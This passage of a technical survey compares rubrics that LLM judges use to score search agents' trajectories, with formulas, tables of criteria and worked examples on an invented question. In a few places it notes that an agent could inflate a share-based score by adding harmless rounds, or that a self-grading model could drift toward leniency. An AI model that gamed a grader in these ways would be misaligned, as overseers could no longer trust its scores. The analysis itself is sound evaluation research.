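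Huang and colleagues estimate the same thing from the model's own probabilities. They take what the agent actually wrote after search $t$ and compute how likely the model finds it with that search in the history ($P_t^+$) and without it ($P_t^-$):

$$h_t = \frac{P_t^+}{P_t^-}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A ratio near 1 suggests that the agent would have done much the same without the search. The researchers compared the ratio with GPT-5.6's labels on 300 runs. Among searches that made the correct answer more likely, GPT-5.6 labeled 34.9% of those with a ratio below their run's average as repeated, compared with 13.5% of those above it. A low ratio therefore seems to identify wasted searches, though the paper reports no human check of the labels. The measure also removes the agent's reasoning and query along with the results, so the ratio partly reflects the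 agent following its own plan.

**Grounding the answer** means supporting it with evidence, but researchers disagree about what counts as evidence. Xu and colleagues compare the answer with the agent's last block of reasoning, while Fan and colleagues compare it with the retrieved text. The two comparisons give different results for the real Levi Casey run, where the answer follows from the agent's reasoning about the county seat but not from the retrieved passages.

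Even the narrower comparison gives different results depending on the method. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, a check for the answer's words in the final reasoning passed 77.4% of runs, while a model trained to detect whether one text implies another passed 46.1% of the same runs.

To score the use of evidence, the judge needs the passages themselves, the reasoning that followed, the next query and the final answer, which is more than the other criteria require.

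### Stopping

Let $s$ be the first round after which the agent has enough evidence to support its answer, and $n$ the number of rounds it searched. The agent stopped too early if $n < s$, and searched for $n - s$ rounds too many if $n > s$.

The judge can't determine $s$ by counting searches. The Levi Casey question needs four facts (birthplace, capital, neighbouring city and county), and the agent in the invented run stopped after four searches. But it wasted one round on the capital and never looked up the county, so its evidence never sufficed. The judge also can't infer sufficiency from a correct answer, since the agent might have guessed.

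Fan and colleagues have their judge record this view explicitly. At each step, it labels the evidence gathered so far as none, partial or sufficient, and it identifies the first step with sufficient evidence. It also labels each search as useful or redundant. These labels show why the judge marked an agent as stopping at the wrong time.

Some schemes can't penalise early stopping. The *CriticSearch* prompt tells the judge to ignore the answer and rate only the searches, and the labels in *BiCAA* also apply only to searches. Neither scheme can deduct points for a search the agent never made, so the missing county wouldn't lower the score. The closest criterion in *F2DR* is "planning comprehensiveness", which requires the plan to cover every kind of information the question calls for.

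A search that confirms an earlier finding is the hardest case to score. The middle mark in Fan and colleagues' rubric, "defensible but inefficient", seems to fit it. *BiCAA*, by Huang and colleagues, counts the search as useful if it independently corroborates a fact that is still unresolved, whereas *CriticSearch*'s rule against redundant information would make it bad. *BiCAA*'s rule is the most sensible of the three because it depends on whether the fact was in doubt. A second search is good practice when a claim rests on one weak source, but not for a settled fact such as South Carolina's capital.

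Unnecessary searches can also lead to a wrong answer. In one of Fan and colleagues' cases, the question was when the father of Otto II, Prince of Anhalt-Aschersleben, died. The agent's first search identified the father as Otto I and gave his death as 25 June 1304. The agent searched twice more, moved on to Otto I's father, and answered 1266.

The judge's prompt should also state the agent's limits and instructions. Fan and colleagues' agents could take at most four steps, but the judge's prompt didn't mention the limit, so an agent that ran out of steps could look like one that gave up. The visual-history agent's instructions also required it to search if any necessary knowledge was missing or uncertain. A judge that isn't given this instruction might penalise the agent for following it.

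### Over-searching and under-searching measured directly

Two groups have measured stopping faults without a process rubric. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define over-searching as retrieving information the model already has, and under-searching as failing to look up information it lacks. They tested two small agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on four sets of multi-step questions.

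The paper's test for over-searching was to ask the model to answer each of the agents' search queries from memory and the preceding context. By this test, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were unnecessary. The test for under-searching was to check what the agents wrote in steps without a search, which was wrong in 63% of those steps for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. The paper treats these error rates as rates of under-searching, which probably overstates the problem, because a step can also go wrong through bad reasoning on good evidence.

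This definition of over-searching conflicts with grounding. Suppose the model in the invented run knew that Forest Acres is in Richland County. Wu and colleagues' test would count looking up the county as an over-search, while a grounding criterion would deduct points for not looking it up. The test also uses hindsight, since an agent that recalls a fact correctly may not know that its memory is right. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide which criterion takes priority. If the user needs an answer with sources, the search was necessary whatever the model remembered.

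Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing past the point where the model has the correct outcome. They don't try to find that point in single runs, because a model may be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads more. They look instead for the stage at which more searching stops improving accuracy across a whole set of questions. Their measure is Tokens Per Correctness, the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones. The cost of answering question $q$ is

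$$\text{Cost}(q) = g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,|S_q|$$

where $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $|S_q|$ the number of searches. On this scale, the wasted third round of the Levi Casey run costs at least as much as writing 500 tokens.

When the researchers raised the search limit from 0 to 19 for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, most of the gain in accuracy came with the first search. Accuracy peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while the cost per correct response kept rising. Developers can use these results to decide where to set a search limit, but a judge can't determine from them whether a particular run should have ended after three rounds or ten.

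Half of the 1,188 questions in their test have no proper answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and the correct response is to say so. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstentions on the others fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most stopping criteria don't cover unanswerable questions. For these questions, the agent will never find evidence that supports an answer, so a judge that requires such evidence would fault the agent whenever it stopped. The rubric also needs to let the agent stop when the evidence shows that a question is unanswerable.

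### A five-criterion rubric in use

Fan and colleagues built their rubric to find out why an agent does worse when it reads its history as an image. The judge scores each of five criteria 0, 1 or 2.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence uptake | Ignores or contradicts the evidence | Uses part of it | Uses the key facts correctly |
| Entity and relation tracking | Drifts or confuses them | Mixed | Keeps them straight throughout |
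| Query progression | Redundant or irrelevant queries | Some new information | Aims at exactly what is missing |
| Stopping calibration | Answers too early, or searches needlessly | Defensible but inefficient | Searches and answers at the right time |
| Answer grounding | Unsupported or contradicted | Partly supported | Fully supported by what it retrieved |

The researchers sampled 2,800 questions and showed the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, different agents' complete runs on each question under anonymous labels. The judge didn't see the reference answers or know which runs had succeeded. The researchers deliberately oversampled rare patterns, so they weighted the scores to match the full set of questions. Five requests failed because of the provider's content filter, leaving 2,795 valid judgments.

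The middle column of results is for CAPS, the researchers' own method, which trains a visual-history agent to imitate a text-history one.

| Criterion | Visual history | Visual history with CAPS | Text history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence uptake | 1.109 | 1.221 | 1.330 |
| Entity and relation tracking | 1.181 | 1.301 | 1.408 |
| Query progression | 1.131 | 1.207 | 1.232 |
| Stopping calibration | 1.008 | 1.062 | 1.075 |
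| Answer grounding | 1.080 | 1.186 | 1.259 |
| Total out of 10 | 5.509 | 5.977 | 6.304 |

The text-history agent scores highest on every criterion. But nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings, and the paper acknowledges that human evaluation would strengthen its conclusions. The agents' names were hidden from the judge, but their writing styles were still visible. The visual-history agent wrote about 161 tokens per step and the other two about 68, so a bias against long reasoning could by itself have led the judge to favour the same agents.

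The two agents' stopping scores are nearly equal, at 1.008 and 1.075, but the judge's error tags suggest that they had quite different problems. The judge tagged the visual-history agent for 946 premature answers and 433 redundant confirmations, and the text-history agent for 645 premature answers and 832 redundant confirmations. The rubric gives 0 for either fault, so these differences probably offset each other in the average. The tags are raw counts from the unweighted sample, so they are only a rough guide.

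A separate test that used no judge supports the first half of this account. Both agents received the same questions and histories. At the first decision after a search, the visual-history agent answered immediately 55.4% of the time and the text-history agent 29.8%. A rubric meant for diagnosis should therefore score early and late stopping separately.

The tags also don't match the word-overlap measure. At the 0.8 threshold, the visual-history agent repeated earlier queries more often than the text-history agent (9.80 against 7.39 on the paper's scale), but the judge gave it far fewer tags for redundant confirmation. Both results could be right, because an agent can confirm a known fact in completely new words, but neither measure can replace the other.

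### One fault charged twice

Under Fan and colleagues' rubric, the third round of the Levi Casey run could lower both the query progression score, because the query is redundant, and the stopping score, because the search is needless. The agent made only one mistake, but the prompt has no instruction for the judge to deduct points for it only once.

The six process criteria in *F2DR* overlap in a similar way. Each is scored pass or fail, and any deviation is a fail. The last column shows how the invented run would probably score on each.

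| Criterion | Passes if | Invented Levi Casey run |
|---|---|---|
| Intent understanding | The reasoning identifies what the user asked for and any unstated constraints | Pass |
| Search atomicity | Each keyword covers one unit of meaning | Version B passes, version A is unclear |
| Reasoning–planning consistency | Every gap noted in the reasoning has a matching search | Fail only if the agent noted the missing county |
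| Gap resolution | Each search closes a specific gap, with no redundancy | Fail, because of round 3 |
| Planning comprehensiveness | The plan covers all the information needed | Fail, because of the county |
| Iteration innovation | Each round adds something new | Fail, because of round 3 |

The repeated search fails two criteria and the missing county search fails one, or two if the agent had noticed the gap. The omission seems to deserve the larger penalty, since it left the answer unsupported, while the repeat took a little extra time. Strictness also varies widely between judge models. On runs that humans had preferred, the average score for the search process was 0.28 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge and 0.98 with Qwen3-8B. Both judges used the same wording, so "any deviation" evidently doesn't make clear how large a deviation must be to count.

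A single misreading can even lower the score on every criterion. One of Fan and colleagues' questions asks for the birth date of John Jacob Astor VI's mother. The visual-history agent's first search correctly identified her as Madeleine Force, but the results also mentioned Nancy Astor, and the agent looked up Nancy Astor's birthday and gave that as its answer. The judge took both points off for every criterion, including query progression and stopping, for a score of 0 out of 10, although all the problems came from confusing two people.

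Evidence uptake, entity tracking and grounding, the criteria most likely to lose points together after a misreading, account for 0.627 of the 0.795-point gap between the text-history and visual-history agents' totals. The text-history agent may well be better at handling evidence, but the gap partly reflects the decision to give that ability three of the five criteria.

One fault can also cause another. The agent that overlooked Corrigan's start date then searched for it again, which a judge could count as both unused evidence and repetition. Under a rubric like AI-SearchPlanner's, which sets a separate deduction for each fault, the agent would lose points for both.

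Mutually exclusive labels prevent this. A search in *BiCAA* gets exactly one of three labels, and the prompt fixes the order in which the judge considers them. In *CriticSearch*, a search that is vague, redundant and misleading still gets a single "bad" label. The drawback is that a developer can't tell from the label which of these faults the search had.

A rubric with several criteria can keep that detail if it assigns each fault to only one criterion. Repetition could cover duplicate searches made before there was enough evidence, and stopping could cover anything after that point. Round 3 of the Levi Casey run would then count only as repetition, and the missing county search only as stopping too early. When one fault leads to others, the judge could deduct points only for the earliest and list the rest. This requires the judge to find the earliest fault, which even the best judge on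 TELBench did in fewer than a quarter of runs.

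## A deduction rubric worked through

Mei and colleagues print the whole prompt for AI-SearchPlanner's judge, so a reader can work out by hand how the judge's deductions become a score. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plans the searches and is the only one the researchers train. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes the answer from what the planner found and also acts as the LLM judge. The judge reads everything up to the planner's handover in one call, so it grades the search without seeing the final answer or the reference answer.

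### The prompt and its score bands

The rubric has six criteria, called "dimensions" in the prompt. Most deductions apply once per run, however often the fault occurs, but those for search precision and timeliness apply once for each round that has the fault.

| Dimension | Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference resolution | A query in any round has an unclear reference, such as "its price" | 3, fixed |
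| | References are handled inconsistently across rounds | 2, fixed |
| Strategy coherence | No logical thread: the agent ignores earlier results, keeps searching for what it already has, or repeats over half its queries | 3, fixed |
| | Two or three obviously repetitive rounds, or a strategy that jumps about | 2, fixed |
| | Slight repetition within a reasonable strategy | 1, fixed |
| Search precision | Query too broad | 1 per round |
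| | Query too specific | 1 per round |
| Use of information | Key information found but not used, or an obvious gap with no search aimed at it | 2, fixed |
| | Weak use of information, redundant searches or imprecise follow-up | 1, fixed |
| Coverage and stopping | The user's core requirements are not covered | 2, fixed |
| | Stopping too early or too late | 1, fixed |
| | Every search takes the same angle | 1, fixed |
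| Timeliness | No date on a time-sensitive query | 0.5 per round |
| | A needless date | 0.5 per round |

The judge then places the run in one of five bands.

| Score | Total deduction |
|---|---|
| 5 | No obvious defects |
| 4 | Up to 1 |
| 3 | Around 2 |
| 2 | Around 3 |
| 1 | 4 or more |

If $D$ is the total deduction, the bands amount to roughly

$$S = \max(1,\ 5 - D)$$

The half points make the match inexact. A run that loses only 0.5 belongs in band 4, although the formula gives 4.5. Totals of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 fall between bands, so the judge has to decide which way to round. Mei and colleagues don't explain how they convert this score into their process reward, which has a maximum of 0.5, but dividing by ten would fit.

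The examples in the prompt mostly come from consumer questions, such as "phone recommendations" (too broad) or the price of something the user mentioned earlier. In a running conversation, the agent often has to work out what the user means by "it" before searching, which probably explains the heavy penalty for unclear references. The training questions, however, are self-contained, and the agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so adding today's date to a query would not help. The rubric seems to suit a commercial search assistant better than the experiments in the paper.

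### The Levi Casey run scored twice

The table shows the scores for both versions of the invented run. The levels within a dimension are alternatives, so the judge applies only the largest deduction that fits. Under coverage and stopping, however, the lines describe separate faults, so the judge applies every deduction that fits.

| Fault | Matching line | Every matching line | Each fault once |
|---|---|---|---|
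| "It" in round 4 (version A only) | Unclear reference | 3 | 3 |
| Repeated search in round 3 | Coherence: slight repetition | 1 | 1 |
| No search for the county | Use of information: obvious gap, no search | 2 | – |
| | Stopping too early | 1 | 1 |
| **Version A: total and score** | | **7, score 1** | **5, score 1** |
| **Version B: total and score** | | **4, score 1** | **2, score 3** |

Version B scores 1 or 3 depending on how the judge treats overlapping lines, which the prompt doesn't specify. The missing county matches two lines because an agent that stops too early nearly always leaves a gap it should have searched for. The repeated search also matches two lines, since "redundant searches" appears under both use of information and coherence. The second match adds nothing to the deduction here only because the missing county has already triggered a larger deduction in that dimension.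 In a run with no missing county, the judge would deduct 2 points for the repeated search instead of 1.

Even if a judge deducts for each fault only once, it still has to choose which line of the rubric to apply. The table puts the missing county under stopping, a 1-point deduction. Under use of information, the deduction would be 2 points, and version B would score 2. A strict judge could also argue that the county was the user's core requirement, since the question asks for nothing else. The deduction for missing a core requirement is also 2 points, but its description, "far from user's intent", hardly fits a run that found three of the four facts.

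Some levels also overlap within a dimension. If only one query has an unclear reference, the agent has handled references inconsistently, which is a 2-point deduction, but it has also used an unclear reference in "any round", which is a 3-point deduction. It's hard to think of a run that would match only the 2-point line. Similarly, three repetitive rounds out of five are both "two or three" and more than half.

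University examiners have dealt with this problem for much longer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade law exams, explains that German law forbids examiners to count an error twice. If a student makes a mistake and then reasons correctly from it, examiners must not deduct marks for that mistake again in the later steps, though new errors still count. That rule covers an error that carries through an answer, while the missing county is one error that fits two descriptions, but the objection is the same. The rubric guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of general reasoning tasks, avoid the overlap at the design stage by requiring each item to test exactly one aspect and to be scored independently of the others.

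Separate rubric items won't fully prevent the judge from deducting points twice for the same flaw if its score on one item affects its scores on the others. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes "criteria entanglement", the tendency of LLM judges to give similar scores on every criterion even when an answer is clearly weaker on some. So a judge that has just marked a query as vague may be too quick to mark the strategy as incoherent.

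The real Levi Casey run scores the same as version B. Its fifth and last query was "county that contains Columbia, South Carolina", which passages from round 3 had already answered. The agent still needed a neighbouring city but didn't search for one again. If the judge deducted for each fault once, it would take off 1 point for the repeat and 1 for stopping early, leaving a score of 3. If it deducted for every matching line, it would take off 4 points, leaving a score of 1. Neither score reflects the agent's worst mistake, its invalid inference about the county, because the rubric has no line for a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence.

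### Where the score stops falling

The fixed deductions can total 12 points: 3 for references, 3 for coherence, 2 for use of information and 4 for coverage and stopping. The per-round deductions can add 1.5 points a round, or 7.5 over the five rounds that the Wikipedia experiments allow. A run could therefore lose 19.5 points, but the score reaches its minimum after 4 points are deducted, so a run that loses 4 points gets the same score as one that loses 19.5.

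This affects the comparison the example was designed for. If the judge deducts for every matching line, rewording "cities that border it" removes 3 points of deductions but leaves the score at 1, so an agent in training would get no credit for the better query. If the judge deducts for each fault only once, the same change raises the score from 1 to 3. The increase is still 1 point less than the deduction removed, because version A's total was already below the floor.

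The floor stops one terrible run from dominating an average, and a developer who only wants to discard bad runs doesn't need to know how bad they are. The floor causes more trouble in training, especially early on, when an agent is likely to have several faults at once and needs credit for fixing them one at a time.

### Longer runs lose more points

Per-round deductions penalize longer runs. Suppose an agent makes every second query too broad. In a two-round run it loses 1 point and scores 4, while in an eight-round run it loses 4 and scores 1, although its error rate is the same in both. Since harder questions usually need more rounds, the agent will tend to score lower on them even if its queries are no worse.

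Some fixed deductions also become more likely as a run gets longer, because a single bad round is enough to trigger them. If each query has a 10% chance of containing an unclear reference, independently of the others, the chance of losing 3 points in a run of $T$ single-query rounds is

$$1 - 0.9^T$$

That is 41% for five rounds and 65% for ten rounds, the maximum in the paper's web experiments. This deduction is capped at 3 points, whereas the precision deductions keep growing.

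The rubric's length penalty may be deliberate, because unnecessary rounds take time and money. But Mei and colleagues already have a separate, adjustable reward term for using fewer rounds and queries. When that term is on, the agent is penalized twice for length. The rubric's penalty probably had a modest effect in their experiments. With the separate term off, the trained agent averaged only 2.26 rounds on the Wikipedia questions, and the rubric's penalty didn't stop it from learning to search more often during training.

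### A pronoun costs as much as a bad strategy

The judge deducts 3 points for one unclear reference, the same as for a search with no logical thread. An otherwise perfect run with one unclear "it" therefore scores 2.

In the paper's second case study, the agent had to find when alcohol sales start in the state where *Storm of the Century* was filmed, and the question identified the series through a chain of clues about authors. Two of the agent's five queries asked for an author they already named: "author of the book Storm of the Century by Stephen King" and "author of the book Dolores Claiborne by Stephen King". The agent also assumed that the series was filmed in Maine because the story is set there, though no retrieved passage confirmed this. Its answer, 5 a.m., was right. The rubric deducts 2 points for two obviously repetitive rounds, and no line clearly covers the guess about Maine.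 It can therefore deduct less for wasting two rounds out of five than for using one pronoun in a query, even if the search engine returned the right page for that query.

The deduction for an unclear reference would be easier to defend if it depended on the results the query returned, or if it were smaller and applied to each unclear query. An unclear reference often makes the query and the rest of the search fail, which is a reason to be strict, but the later faults will lower the score anyway.

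### Only a number comes back

The prompt requires the judge to return only a score, with no explanation or analysis. A score of 3 could mean that the agent sent two broad queries, missed the user's core requirement, jumped between topics or left the date off four queries. A developer who sees only the 3 can't tell which fault the judge found or check whether the agent made it.

The judge also doesn't show how it adds up the deductions. Nagl points out that language models make mistakes when adding up marks, and recommends leaving the total to code. Here the judge has to find the faults, choose a rubric line for each, add the deductions and convert the total to a band, so if the score is wrong, nobody can see which step failed. The prompt's final instruction makes this worse. It includes "entity decomposition completeness" among the things to focus on, although this isn't one of the six dimensions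 and has no deduction attached. A judge could take points off for it without breaking any rule.

Mei and colleagues report no check of this judge against human raters. Their process reward rose during training, which shows that the agent learned to get higher scores from this judge, but not that a person would find its searches better.

### What the scheme does well

The prompt is still much better than asking a model to rate a search from 1 to 5. It lists the faults and gives examples of most of them, so two judges at least look for the same things, and a developer who disagrees with a deduction can change that line without rewriting the rest. The output is only a few tokens long, which matters when a training run produces many thousands of searches to grade. Every search gets a score on the same scale, which the training code can add to the outcome reward. Training with the process reward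 gave slightly higher average accuracy than training without it.

### Itemising the deductions and adding them in code

The most useful repair is to have the judge list each deduction with the round, the words at fault and the rubric line. Several existing judges produce something close to this. The judge in *F2DR* gives a reason for each pass-or-fail mark, then repeats the marks in a list that code can read. *CriticSearch* (Zhang et al.) asks for a written analysis before the marks, and code can check that every search has one. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which tests legal agents, goes further. For each possible fault, its judge returns a yes or no and the part of the trajectory responsible.

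Code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the run, but not that they show a fault. An omission, such as a missing search, leaves nothing to quote, so Nagl recommends asking for a reason instead. He treats an invented quotation as an error in the grading system, which should lead to another run or a human check and never to a deduction.

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of grading students' handwritten homework, uses a second call to explain the deductions and locate them in the student's work. This keeps the first call short, but an explanation written after the score may only justify that score. Asking the judge to list the faults first, then computing the score from that list, avoids this problem.

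When the judge returns separate items, code can calculate the score. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search within large images by zooming in. Its judge scores five dimensions between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the scores using weights that depend on the question type.

Itemising won't necessarily make the scores more accurate. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of judge on essays and other texts. On student essays, with GPT-4o as the judge, one overall score agreed with human scores at 0.44 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. A checklist method, CheckEval, reached 0.45. The paper's own system, RULERS, reached 0.71, but it adjusts its scores to match 200 human-graded essays as well as using a checklist and checking the evidence. Nagl describes a similar result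 on law-school finals, where scoring each element of the rubric did not improve GPT-5's agreement with the professors. The main reason to itemise is to let people find and correct the judge's mistakes.

### Caps and shares of rounds

A cap limits how many points a judge can deduct for one kind of fault. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, has a judge check whether a model proved the statement it was given. The judge may deduct at most one point for a contradiction, and the grade can't go below zero. Caps on each dimension remove the floor effect only if they add up to no more than the points available, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

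Basing deductions on the share of searches that were wasted removes most of the penalty for longer runs. In *Search-R2* (2026), a judge marks the results of each search as useful or not, and the process reward is the useful share of all searches. The invented Levi Casey run would get 3 out of 4, or 0.75, and a run twice as long with twice as many wasted searches would get the same. One drawback is that an agent can reduce the effect of a fault by adding harmless rounds. Another is that the share doesn't account for searches the agent should have made but didn't.

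For repetition, code can compute the share without a judge. *StepSearch* (2025) sets the penalty for round $t$ as the proportion of its $k$ retrieved documents that earlier rounds had already returned:

$$P^t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big(d_j^{\,t} \in H^{t-1}\big)$$

where $H^{t-1}$ is everything retrieved before round $t$. In the real Levi Casey run, each search returned three passages. Counting each passage as a document, the penalties for the five rounds are 0, 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, an average of 0.27. The pointless last search rightly gets the highest penalty. But round 4, a clear query let down by the retriever, also gets 1/3.

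Caps and shares fit into one formula:

$$S = 5 - \sum_d c_d f_d, \qquad \sum_d c_d = 4$$

Here $c_d$ is the cap for fault type $d$, and $f_d$ is the share of rounds with that fault, or 0 or 1 for a fault of the whole run. In this illustration, the cap is one point each for unclear references, repetition and stopping without enough evidence, and one point for all other faults combined. Version B loses 0.25 for the repeat and 1 for the missing county, and scores 3.75. Version A loses another 0.25 for its vague query and scores 3.5. The two versions now have different scores, and the omission brings a larger deduction than the pronoun.

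No evidence supports these caps, and the formula scores runs like the Bruno Mars one, which are orderly but about the wrong person, too high. If the agent picked the wrong Levi Casey in round 1, the error would count as at most a whole-run fault in one category, so the run would still score 4 out of 5. Under the original rubric, it would probably score 3 for missing the user's core requirement.

Judges make the same mistake when they grade proofs. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a student defined a graph incorrectly and then applied a valid theorem to it. A judge with an ordinary prompt gave credit item by item, even though the first error made the later steps worthless. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings didn't help, because the grades were close together. Nagl describes a more serious failure in a Polish qualifying exam. An LLM judge gave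 three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, despite having the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Nagl's remedy, taken from the literature on law exams, is to decide in advance which errors are that serious and how they affect the score. A search rubric could cap the score at 2 for any run about the wrong person, with no further deductions for the queries that followed from the mistake. Nobody tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish exam, and the judge would still have to notice that the run was about the wrong Levi Casey.

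## Other scoring schemes and how the size of a penalty is chosen

Capping the score of any run about the wrong person lets one serious error outweigh everything else. Some judges cap the score for every fault, and others replace deductions with pass/fail checks. Depending on the scheme, version B of the invented Levi Casey run can score from 0 to about 80% of full marks.

### Scoring by the gravest error

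Da Costa and Souza Filho sort errors into four grades and attach a fixed score to each.

| Score | Worst error in the run |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | None |
| 0.7 | Minor: the answer is only partly correct or contains irrelevant information |
| 0.4 | Moderate: the right information is in the results, but the agent misreads it |
| 0.2 | Major: the answer doesn't address the question, or the agent stops before searching enough |
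| 0 | Critical: the answer comes from the model's own knowledge, even if it is correct |

They don't explain how to score a run with several errors. The natural reading is that the gravest one decides:

$$S = \min_{e \in E} v(e)$$

where $E$ is the set of errors the judge found and $v(e)$ is the score attached to error $e$. A run with no errors scores 1.

In version B, the agent never searched for the county. That counts as stopping before searching enough, so the run scores 0.2. If the model already knew which county Forest Acres is in, the answer comes from the model's own knowledge and the run scores 0, even though the answer is correct. AI-SearchPlanner's deduction rubric has no deduction for answering from memory, so the same run would still score 3 out of 5 if the judge deducted once for each fault, or 4 without the repeated search.

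Da Costa and Souza Filho treat answering from memory as the worst error because it makes the system unreliable, especially when the model is small and has limited knowledge. That is reasonable if users expect sourced answers. But the log doesn't show where the county came from, so the judge has to guess, and whether the answer gets 0.2 or 0 depends on that guess.

If one fault fits two descriptions, this scale deducts no more than the penalty for the more serious one. But an agent's score doesn't improve if it fixes only its lesser faults. Versions A and B both score 0.2, and they would still tie if the list included vague queries as a minor error.

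### A model that grades its own runs

The judge in that study is the search agent itself, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After each run, it receives its own trajectory and the reference answer, and must score the run and explain the score. This avoids loading a second model or paying for an outside judge.

The base model's scores varied widely. To make them more consistent, da Costa and Souza Filho took 5,000 examples graded by GPT-4.1 and fine-tuned the model on those gradings for three passes. On 500 held-out cases, its root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.12:

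$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - g_i)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for case $i$ and $g_i$ is the target score, apparently GPT-4.1's.

Neighbouring scores on the scale are 0.2 or 0.3 apart. If the model was never more than one level off, an RMSE of 0.12 means it gave the wrong score in between 16% and 36% of cases. If its only mistakes were the largest possible, confusing 0 with 1, it made them in 1.4% of cases. The second pattern would be more worrying in training, because a few terrible runs would earn full marks, but the RMSE is the same for both.

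The figure also measures only how well a small model imitates GPT-4.1. The study has no human ratings of trajectories. It reports 90% agreement between the base model and GPT-4.1-mini, but only on whether final answers were right. Every training update to the agent also changes the model that grades it. The RMSE was measured before reinforcement learning began, so it can't show whether the model later graded its own trajectories more leniently.

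### Weighted checks and short scales

A judge can instead answer a list of yes/no questions. If $v_i$ is 1 when the run passes check $i$ and 0 when it fails, and $w_i$ is the weight of that check, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Assuming the agent never noted the missing county, version B passes three of the six trajectory checks in *F2DR* and scores 0.5 if the checks are weighted equally.

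Short ordinal scales allow partial credit on each criterion. Fan and colleagues' rubric adds up five scores, each from 0 to 2. Version B would probably get 2 for evidence uptake, 2 for keeping track of entities, 1 for query progression, 0 for stopping and 1 for grounding, a total of 6 out of 10. The middle score is useful for grounding because the passages support Forest Acres but not the county.

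These schemes look very different from a running deduction, but for yes/no items the arithmetic can be identical. Let $f_i = 1 - v_i$ be 1 when the run has fault $i$. Then

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Deducting points for each fault gives the same score as adding points for each fault avoided, as long as the deductions add up to exactly the points available. AI-SearchPlanner's deductions add up to more than that, so its scores are cut off at a minimum.

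The judge may still behave differently when it deducts points than when it awards them. A judge that overlooks faults, as the plain judges on TELBench often did, will score too high under deductions. If the rubric awards points only for evidence the judge can cite, a careless judge will score too low.

### Positive and negative criteria together

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software for building rubric judges that lets designers mix the two approaches. Each criterion has a positive weight if it describes a merit and a negative weight if it describes a fault. The score is

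$$S = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{W_+}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies, $W_+$ is the sum of the positive weights, and "clip" raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1.

For the Levi Casey question, a designer might award 1 point for each of the four facts that a retrieved passage supports, and deduct 1 point for repeating a successful search and 1 for an unclear query. Version B finds three facts and repeats one search, so it scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Version A also has the unclear query, so it scores 0.25. If the designer wanted answers from memory to score 0, a penalty of 4 would be enough, because a run can earn at most 4 points.

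When a rubric contains only penalties, the formula changes to

$$S = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(1 - \frac{\text{weight of the faults found}}{\text{weight of all the faults listed}}\right)$$

This makes the score depend on how many faults the rubric lists. Suppose it lists unclear queries, repetition and stopping without evidence, at 1 point each. Version B has two of the three faults and scores 0.33. If the designer adds two faults that Version B doesn't have, say needless dates and overly narrow queries, Version B scores 0.6 for the same search. In the mixed formula, adding penalties that don't apply has no effect, because only the positive weights are in the denominator.

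The judge in *Autorubric* can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The designer decides in advance whether to skip that criterion or give it no credit, partial credit or a fail. This option would suit a criterion about whether a fact came from memory.

Another mixed scheme scores an error lower than an omission. For its clinical-judgment criteria, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an explicit error. The scores are averaged, converted to a percentage and kept between 0 and 100. With one criterion for each of the four Levi Casey facts, a run that found three and said nothing about the county would score 75, while a run that found the same three but named the wrong county would score 62.5.

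The size of that penalty affects what the benchmark seems to show. When staging a cancer, the models got 48.2% of the decision criteria wrong and omitted 3.1%. In follow-up care, they got 1.0% wrong and omitted 30.4%. The half-point penalty takes up to about 24 points off the average decision score in staging and about half a point in follow-up. Staging would still be the weaker phase without the penalty, but by a much smaller margin.

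### Weights that depend on the task

Chen and colleagues' HaPRL judge grades searches within images. It assigns each question to one of four types and weights its five scores based on that type.

| Question type | Target | Evidence | Progress | Tool use | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Reading text | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
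| Counts and relations | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attributes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

"Target" is whether the agent looks for what the question asks about, and "progress" is whether each action adds information. Questions about text get the highest evidence weight because the agent must obtain a legible view. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{out}} \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k s_k$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Code outside the judge computes the sum.

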